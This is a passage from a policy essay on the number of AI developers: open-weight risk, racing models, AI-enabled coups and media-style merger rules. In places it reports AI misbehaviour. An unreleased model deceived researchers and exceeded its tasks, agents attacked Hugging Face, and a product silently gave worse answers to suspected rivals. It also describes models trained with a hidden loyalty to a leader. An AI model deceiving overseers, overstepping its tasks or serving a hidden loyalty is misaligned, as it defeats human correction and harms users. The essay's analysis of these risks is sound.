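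AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

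AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show that any of these models could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI didn't make a special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models' safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but inconsistently. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro made less progress per attempt.

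In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models had kept the same lag, they would have caught up between August and November, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict this. Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months itself from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

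Evidence on biology is less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that arise in the lab. It also put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If that gap held for biology, open models would have had comparable skills by about August 2026. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, and an open-weight developer may have left some biology out of its training data.

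These all measure what models can do, and they don't establish how much harm people have done with them. Releasing a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Hacking takes much less beyond a computer, so models that do well on tests will probably be used in real attacks sooner in cybersecurity than in biology.

### What a release adds

Supporters of open weights often argue that critics should look at marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with a model than with the search engines, textbooks and other models they already have. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools and 11% with a new model, releasing the model accounts for only one percentage point of the 11%.

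This is a reasonable test, but its result depends largely on the choice of comparison. When an open model matches a closed one from five months earlier, the release adds no new skill, but it makes the skill cheaper and lets people use it with nobody watching. The more criminals someone thinks monitoring stops, the larger they will judge this change to be.

The test also becomes less protective as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each adding one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success. Every release looks harmless compared with the previous one, but together they double the chance from 10% to 20%. Unlike a lone open-weight developer, each can also truthfully say that holding back would achieve little because a rival will soon release something similar. A regulator could address the first problem by comparing every release with the tools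 available on a fixed date. The second is harder to solve because the rival may be in another country.

A fair test must also count the harm that a release prevents, as when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Open weights also let a hospital or a bank examine its own weaknesses without sending the details to an AI company, and AISI uses them in some of its safety research. But a closed developer could have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving verified security teams a model with fewer restrictions, so the episode is stronger evidence for giving access to defenders than for giving it to everyone.

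Defenders can also use the months before open models catch up. AISI describes this lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar skills without supervision. A software company can send a fix for a flaw to millions of computers within days. Protecting people against a pathogen takes much longer, so the same lag helps much less, and the case for releasing a model with strong biological skills is weaker.

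### Activists and other people who need their own copy

Some people need a model that no company can monitor or switch off. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. Gladstein, whose foundation trains activists to use AI, reports that activists have used it to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely.

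Open weights also bear on the risk of capture. A government that can't change what a foreign developer's model tells people may still be able to frighten them out of asking, and a model on their own machine protects them from that. *Open Questions On Open Weights* acknowledges that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, but also that nobody can then keep criminals from using it.

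AISI worries most about models that dissidents can't yet run at home. Gladstein concedes that a model small enough for a phone can't power the assistants that activists need. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis capability index, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. A government could therefore restrict only the most capable releases and, for now, take little away from someone with a laptop. This compromise will probably get harder, because a future laptop model may be able to do what requires a server today.

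### Whether a ban would work

American policy long did not restrict open weights. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights covered only closed models, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. A California safety bill that included open models met an intense backlash, and the governor vetoed it. Senator Josh Hawley later introduced a bill to ban importing AI models from China and exporting American ones there.

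The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, after reports that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter comparing open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells the chips needed to run them.

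Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

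Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether the United States could even implement a ban on Chinese models. It could stop a bank from using Kimi, because banks obey the law and have auditors. It could do much less about a criminal who already has a copy or can download one from a foreign website. The ban would therefore mostly affect lawful users, who would lose the open-weight models they now rely on most. Customers would then depend even more on a few closed developers. A ban on releasing new weights would have more effect, but only on developers the government can reach.

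Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The advanced chips needed to train the largest models seem the obvious target, because governments can block chip sales but can't recall weights after publication. Requiring a license to publish weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system. Without them, an official who decides which models are too dangerous to publish might also reject models for their politics.

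Some proposals try to make releases safer without forbidding them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which developers share riskier models less widely. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open-weight models are harder to control but argues that if American developers withdrew, the rest of the world would use Chinese models. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to pay developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards, and to prefer such models in its own purchasing where they suit an agency's work. He also thinks that two countries with leading open-weight developers would find it easier to agree on common safety rules, because both would be giving up something comparable.

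Hedlin also proposes that closed developers sell open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' answers. This would produce more American open models, and perhaps safer ones, but they would be somewhat less independent.

### Open weights with Beijing's permission

China's government has more say over the supply of open-weight models than any other government, because Chinese developers make most of the leading ones. President Xi Jinping told a conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Shortly before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance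 and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options that included barring public release (CNAS, 2026).

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The draft's restrictions on open weights are fairly light. Technology that is already public is exempt, and a ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company applied. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

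The ministry's stated reasons include misuse. It would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and of certain technologies involving pathogens, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. How this would affect a general-purpose model that is good at hacking depends on the technical thresholds in the final list.

So far the controls have not stopped the releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* still treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear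 it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so.

Even an automatic licence could let the government reward developers whose models express views it likes. Users abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded, whatever Beijing decided. But open models now match closed models released only a few months earlier, so without new releases those copies would soon fall well behind.

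## One AI project or several: racing, mutual checks and seizure of power

Even if nobody releases a dangerous model, the number of developers may affect how carefully each one works, because having close rivals gives a developer a reason to hurry. Without them, a developer can take its time, but nobody with comparable technology is watching it, and its leaders could become more powerful than anyone who might want to stop them.

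### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to hurry when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

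Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when *µ* is larger. If *µ* is 2, the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost of the cut is the added risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n* when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

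*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five settle at a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. A given cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both cases. But each of the five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

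The chance of disaster rises to 44% if each of the five teams learns its own capability, because weaker teams take fewer precautions. It is 45% if they all know one another's capabilities, because the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind. AI developers get much of this knowledge from public leaderboards.

More teams can sometimes lower the risk. This can happen when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

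In the 20% example, each team can expect a payoff of 0.48. If all five agreed to take full precautions, each could expect 0.6, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and encouraging teams to merge. If all the teams merged into one, it would have no rivals and would take full precautions. However, their calculation leaves out any harm from the power that a merged team would have. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release many models and can lose customers or face lawsuits when one goes wrong.

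### What developers did in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

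Competition evidently doesn't force a developer to release everything it builds. But OpenAI already had a new model on sale, and two months later it had another, so the delay probably cost it fairly little. Customers also don't want an assistant that deceives them or uses their apps without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that mainly endangered other people.

Some employees thought their companies were not being careful enough. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Resignations are good evidence of what some well-informed people think of their employers, but weak evidence that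 competition is to blame, because a government laboratory with no rivals could also be careless.

Days after the resignation at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), the company's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

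- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and that they had started work by November. The weak point of any agreement between racing teams is that each can gain by cheating in secret, and evaluators address this.

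When the head of a leading developer says that competition makes AI more dangerous, that is significant evidence. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and a company in the lead may benefit from a rule that slows everyone. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also responded favourably. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race should respond that way to a binding agreement, since it would leave all of them better off, but companies hoping to form a cartel would respond the same way.

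None of these cases shows what the same developers would have done with fewer rivals. Nobody has a natural experiment for AI developers like the town-by-town arrival of Fox News. The public also hears about cancelled releases much more often than about tests that a company cut short.

### How a single project could take power

If racing were the only danger, merging the developers would be an obvious solution. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the main reason to hesitate. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even a stable democracy, and that a single leading project would make this much easier. The argument depends on four premises:

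1. AI will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and its developer will be able to run millions of copies.
2. This AI can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation leaders now need.
3. The leaders of an AI project, or of its government, can make the AI serve them personally.
4. Nobody else has AI good enough to discover this or resist it.

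Forethought said in its April 2025 paper that the necessary capabilities were far beyond those of existing models. They are closer now, since AI already does some of the work of building its successors. But several of the paper's scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers, and building those is a separate engineering problem.

People's reluctance to obey illegal orders has long protected countries from coups. AI could remove that protection, but governments could help preserve it by dividing command of military AI among many officers. Automating even part of an army might be dangerous, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

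Forethought describes several ways to make AI serve one person. A president could insist that military systems obey the commander-in-chief. An executive could keep the most capable models for himself, citing security. He could also order obedient AI engineers to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty to him. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, including systems sold to the army. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Forethought isn't sure whether detection will keep up as models improve.

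The number of projects matters most for the fourth premise. If several projects are about equally capable, each can examine the others' systems, and an army can buy from more than one. If one project is far ahead, only its own AI is advanced enough to inspect its products, and that AI may share the secret loyalty. A lone project also has no competitor pushing it to sell its best models, so outsiders fall further behind. Buying from separate suppliers is not enough if they all use the same project's AI to design their weapons.

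More projects also mean more people in a position to attempt a takeover. Suppose a lone project has a 5% chance of producing a successful coup. If five projects replace it, and their chances are independent, the overall risk falls only if competition reduces each project's chance to about 1% or less. By Forethought's reasoning, competition could do this, because each plotter would face four rivals with similar AI. But this protection disappears if one of the five gets well ahead. That could happen even without a merger, because training costs are rising and the first developer to automate its research might leave the rest behind.

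### The case for a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to combine Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Supporters expect a single project to race less, better protect its model from theft and give overseers one place to inspect. It could also spend more on safety than any one company can.

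Forethought agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams can compete inside one organisation and regulation could also slow separate companies. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computers might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down.

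A merged project would have more money for security and would probably have government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies had, it might give spies more ways in.

One project is easier to inspect than five, but the government inspecting it would also be its closest partner. Courts, legislators and allied countries could share the inspecting. Forethought worries that such checks would depend on policy, which a very powerful project could ignore or persuade a government to drop. A company with rivals is under pressure to treat outsiders well even when no policy requires it.

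Forethought is very unsure whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. That seems reasonable, though it depends on how likely one thinks coups are compared with accidents. Someone who expects careless development to cause a catastrophe soon might accept the political risk, especially since bureaucracy might slow a centralised project down. Forethought has also studied the idea of an international project modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Sharing control among countries would make it harder for one president to seize the project, but the project might itself become something like a world government.

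### When rivals check one another

Rival developers can make one another more careful. They have reason to examine one another's models, publicise failures and publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence when it is in the lead, and that its lead makes everyone else move faster.

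Customers may reward caution too. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, expects businesses to choose the safer of two similar models, and thinks some are already wary of Grok. This should do more to prevent harms to customers than harms to other people, such as deaths from a pathogen. Frazier concedes that more leading developers may make the worst outcomes more likely, but argues that concentration guarantees stagnation. One of his examples is the American telegraph company Western Union, which in 1883 charged 38 cents for ten words when twenty words cost 25 cents in England. But the British Post Office had run England's inland telegraphs as a state monopoly since 1870, so the comparison is weak evidence for competition.

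Rival AI developers stop checking one another if they collude, yet a joint slowdown requires them to cooperate. On 18 September 2026, AI users in Florida and California filed *Buist v. Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues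 that existing law already leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

What companies agree to matters more than whether they talk. If they agree to test for the same dangerous capabilities and let outsiders verify the results, they can still compete on price and expose one another's failures. But companies that meet privately to decide how fast everyone may improve could just as easily agree to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents.

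Verification needs some means of enforcement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

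A leading developer can also obstruct the people who might check it. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, then reversed it after researchers objected. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) uses the episode to argue that a few companies have begun to decide who may work on advanced AI. Developers have a legitimate interest in preventing copying, but users who don't know their answers were deliberately made worse can't tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

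Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), call for well-funded public-interest institutions where independent researchers can study the most advanced systems and advise governments. They see this as an alternative to both trusting a few companies and letting anyone download powerful models. The institutions would share knowledge without necessarily publishing weights, much as medical regulators examine a drug without manufacturing it. They think existing evaluators are not independent enough because the companies decide who gets access and what the public learns.

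Such institutions could add people able to detect misconduct without adding another company to the race. This makes the proposal more promising than increasing the number of developers, but it would be expensive. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some of today's leading companies began with similar ideals and changed when they needed more money. They suggest permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists. An institution that depended on only one of these could be pressured by the people it was supposed to check.

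### Two, five and fifty developers

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5. The last row is a separate illustration, in which each rival has an independent 40% chance of detecting and exposing a developer's misconduct.

| | Two developers | Five | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, if nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 20% | 92% |
| Disaster, if each knows only its own | 19% | 44% | 92% |
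| Disaster, if everyone's is public | 23% | 45% | 92% |
| At least one rival exposes misconduct | 40% | 87% | almost 100% |

These numbers come from invented values, so we can't use them to find an ideal number of developers. But the benefit of adding checkers levels off fairly quickly, while the danger from racing keeps growing. The benefit levels off even sooner when the checkers' errors are correlated. By the effective-number formula, four checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and 49 are equivalent to only 2.4. Five teams were safer than two when *µ* was 6 and each team knew only its own capability, but fifty teams under the same conditions would have a 77% chance of disaster.

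With two developers, a single merger or secret bargain removes the only check. Having only two makes a slowdown fairly easy to negotiate, but it makes collusion just as easy. With five, the public can lose one to a merger or a hostile owner and still have four to compare, and a regulator could realistically place evaluators in all five. Five developers under one government would still be a weak defence against that government.

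With fifty equally capable developers, it would be very hard for any one of them to gain exclusive access to the best AI, so the kind of coup Forethought fears would be less likely. But a voluntary slowdown would be almost impossible, since any developer could break it. To slow development, governments would have to impose legal limits in every country where a developer worked.

However, if fifty organisations train models, not all of them are necessarily racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions only in response to the runner-up, so developers far behind add nothing to the danger. Those developers can still help to expose a political slant, because their models provide answers to compare. They would be much less useful for finding a secret loyalty, because weaker AI may not be able to detect it.

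## Ownership limits and merger review applied to AI developers

A government that wants several developers to survive could borrow rules it already applies to newspapers and broadcasters. Media law limits how much one company may own, lets officials stop mergers that would leave too few independent outlets, and requires owners to identify themselves. These rules govern who controls an outlet and mostly don't restrict the opinions it publishes, which is an advantage if the government itself might want to take control of the outlet.

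### A cap on one owner's reach

Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may broadcast. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides, and the Supreme Court has used the scarcity of frequencies to justify rules that it would not accept for newspapers alone. In 1978, for example, the Court let the FCC bar companies from acquiring both a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same city.

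A separate rule bars any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's households. A station's reach includes every household in its area, whether or not they watch. But only half the households in a UHF station's area count, because UHF signals used to be harder to receive. A company with only UHF stations can therefore reach up to 78% of households.

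On 6 August 2026 the FCC (2026) voted to repeal this cap from 11 January 2027, citing "seismic changes" in the media market. It will instead judge each large deal by its effects on local service, competition and viewpoint diversity. According to Johnson (2026), in *FCC Removes Key Limit On Media Ownership*, the vote was 2–1, and critics say that only Congress can remove the cap, including Tom DeLay, the former Republican leader who negotiated the 39% figure in 2004. The broadcaster Nexstar had already obtained a waiver to buy its rival Tegna, and the purchase gave it about 260 stations covering 80% of the country. A judge has ordered Nexstar to keep the two businesses separate during an antitrust lawsuit.

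When officials judge each merger separately, they can use approval as a bargaining tool. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) reports one expert's warning that the FCC's chairman could now "shake down" broadcasters. In Besley and Prat's terms, merger approval is a favour that a government can trade for friendlier news. A fixed limit leaves less room for such trades if officials can't waive it.

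There is little direct evidence of what the cap achieved, because it applied everywhere at once and left researchers no places without it for comparison. Congress abolished the national limit for radio in 1996, and the FCC calls its experience since then positive. Research on radio mergers found more formats relative to the number of stations, but a wider choice of music doesn't show that owners were harder to capture. The national cap limited how many people a single owner could influence, which is the protection most relevant to AI, but it never gave viewers in any one city an extra station.

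A limit on potential reach would not work for AI assistants, since almost anyone with an internet connection can use any of them. Legislators would have to cap actual use. Suppose ChatGPT has 81 of every 100 sessions, as in the widest count. OpenAI would have to lose 42 of those sessions to rivals to get down to 39%. If the people it turned away stopped using assistants instead, the total would shrink, and OpenAI could keep only 12 of its 81 sessions.

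If rivals did take those sessions, no captured developer could handle more than 40% of conversations, and the effective number of developers would rise from about 1.5 to at least 2.8. But a cap can't create a rival worth switching to. Some users would choose another product that runs on the same OpenAI model, so the law would have to count use by developer rather than by product. And OpenAI might find it easiest to comply by ending its free service, which would hurt the users least able to pay.

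Such a cap would also lack the legal basis of the broadcasting rules. Running an assistant doesn't require a broadcast frequency, and although advanced chips are scarce, companies normally buy or rent them. American courts would probably treat a limit on an assistant's audience more like a limit on a newspaper's circulation.

If a cap moved users to existing closed developers, nobody new would hold a dangerous model. But if the cap exempted models that people download, a developer at its limit could extend its influence by publishing its weights. A cap might also narrow the leader's advantage, which makes racing worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though a company that can win only 39% of a market would have less to gain from racing.

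### Britain's public interest test

British ministers can intervene in a media merger even if it poses no threat to competition. The Media & International Directorate's *Proposed acquisition of the Telegraph Media Group Holdings Limited* (2026), a letter from the culture department, sets out four considerations:

- accurate presentation of news
- free expression of opinion
- a sufficient plurality of views in each market for news
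- a sufficient plurality of people controlling the media that serve each audience

The minister first issues a public interest intervention notice. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then reports on competition, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports on whichever of the four considerations the notice lists. The minister decides whether to order a longer investigation, accept promises from the companies or let the deal proceed.

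The sale of the Daily Telegraph shows how this works. Lloyds Bank took control of the newspaper's parent company in June 2023 to recover debts from its owners, the Barclay family. RedBird IMI, a venture backed by the United Arab Emirates, then tried to buy the newspaper. In November 2023 the minister asked Ofcom to report on accuracy and free expression.

When someone buys a newspaper, Ofcom asks whether the buyer would have the ability and the incentive to change its editorial stance or the accuracy of its news. It considers evidence such as the buyer's past conduct, who would have control, and any measures to protect editors. In a 2019 case involving the Evening Standard and the Independent, Ofcom advised against further investigation, partly because other strong shareholders limited what the buyers could do. It also found no sign that the deals had affected either publication's content.

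The Telegraph's editor led a newsroom revolt against the bid, and the government ended the bid by changing the law on foreign states' ownership of newspapers, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*. IMI, the Emirati partner, has since rejected the "methodology, reasoning and conclusions" of Ofcom's report on the bid, according to *Abu Dhabi's IMI rejects UK Ofcom report into Telegraph bid* (2026) in The National, which IMI owns.

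The owner of the Daily Mail later bid for the Telegraph too. On 12 February 2026 the culture secretary, Nandy (2026), told Parliament she was intervening on both plurality grounds and wanted reports from Ofcom and the CMA by 10 June. The government also made an order restricting what the companies could do in the meantime. But on 6 March, three months before the reports were due, the seller's representatives told her that the deal would not go ahead and that they would accept an offer from the German publisher Axel Springer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Telegraph Media Group* (2026). On 14 April Nandy (2026), in *Proposed Sale of The Telegraph*, consented to the new sale and said she was not minded to intervene. Axel Springer completed the £575 million purchase on 30 June.

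Britain ended up with one more independent newspaper owner than it would have had under the Daily Mail deal. The notice may not have caused that deal to fail, but the prospect of a long inquiry gives any seller a reason to prefer a buyer with fewer local titles. The delay is also harmful, because the Telegraph spent three years without a permanent owner. Similar uncertainty would probably do more damage to an AI developer, whose model can become outdated within months.

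Nandy used the power again on 4 November, when she intervened in Sky's purchase of the broadcaster ITV's media business (Manfredi, 2026, *UK Culture Secretary Issues Public Interest Intervention Notice*).

### Article 22 and the Paramount merger

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires every EU country to have a comparable review. Under Article 22, national authorities must assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any competition inquiry. They consider how a merger would affect public opinion and the variety of media, given the companies' other business interests. They also consider protections for editors, whether the companies could survive without the merger, and any commitments the companies offer. They can use the European Commission's annual findings on media freedom as evidence.

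When a merger could affect the EU-wide market for media services, the national authority must first consult the European Board for Media Services, which is made up of representatives of national regulators. The authority must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and explain any departure from it, but the opinion isn't binding. Each country writes its own procedures, and Article 22 sets no threshold for excessive concentration. Under these rules, Hungary's government could not simply have avoided a pluralism review when owners gave more than 400 outlets to one foundation in 2018, but a regulator loyal to the government could still have approved the transfer.

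American merger review is mostly about whether a deal would harm competition. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery was not likely to harm it, according to ABC News' *DOJ signs off on Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026). In Britain, by contrast, Nandy said she was minded to refer the same merger for investigation because of its effect on the plurality of views in news, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt 'minded' to refer Paramount, WBD deal for further scrutiny*.

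A group of American states sued to stop the merger but settled in September. Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota had wanted Paramount to sell CNN as a condition, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted*, but they failed. CNN and CBS News came under one owner in October, and Carragher and Carley estimate that the deal raised the concentration of American online news by about a tenth. The case suggests that competition law alone only weakly protects separate editorial voices, even when several state governments want to defend them.

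### Merger review without a media company

Article 22 covers mergers that involve a media company with editorial responsibility or an online platform that gives access to media content. An AI developer's purchase of a newspaper would therefore need a review if the deal was important enough. Its purchase of another developer probably would not, because neither counts as an editor under the law. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, which gives access to news, so the merger might have qualified if Article 22 had applied by then.

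Britain has been widening the range of media its merger test covers. In 2021 Ofcom advised the government to extend the test to online "news creators", according to a later Ofcom review. In the RedBird IMI case, Ofcom could still consider only the Telegraph's printed newspapers, even though the website carried much the same articles. By 2026 the test's considerations referred to "news media". An assistant that writes its own summary of events arguably creates news, but a test confined to news would not cover most of what people ask an assistant, including personal and moral questions.

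The largest developers have grown mainly by attracting users, a more basic problem that new definitions would not solve. OpenAI didn't need to buy a rival for ChatGPT to get four-fifths of sessions. Some deals also avoid a conventional takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival developer, and licensed its models. The CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it on competition grounds. It later declined to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, finding that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become control.

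Ofcom's question about ability and incentive would still work well for AI. An authority could ask whether a buyer could order changes to training or system prompts, what it would gain from them, and what it had done at other companies. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, which refused. If he bid again, a competition authority would look mainly at market shares and prices, while a plurality authority could also consider how xAI had changed Grok's political answers.

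Britain restricted foreign states' ownership of newspapers after an Emirati-backed bid for one, yet MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state, has held a stake in OpenAI since 2024. A minority stake may bring no influence over a model's values, but none of the media rules requires anyone to check whether it does.

Merger review would protect against value capture by preserving existing rivals, but it would do nothing about a developer that is already dominant. It would not add a new holder of dangerous capabilities, though it could block the kind of merger that Armstrong and colleagues recommend for reducing a race. Reviewers would also have to consider what happens to a failing developer if they block its sale, because a bankrupt company's weights might go to the highest bidder. Under Article 22, they would need to consider security as well as survival.

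### What owners would have to disclose

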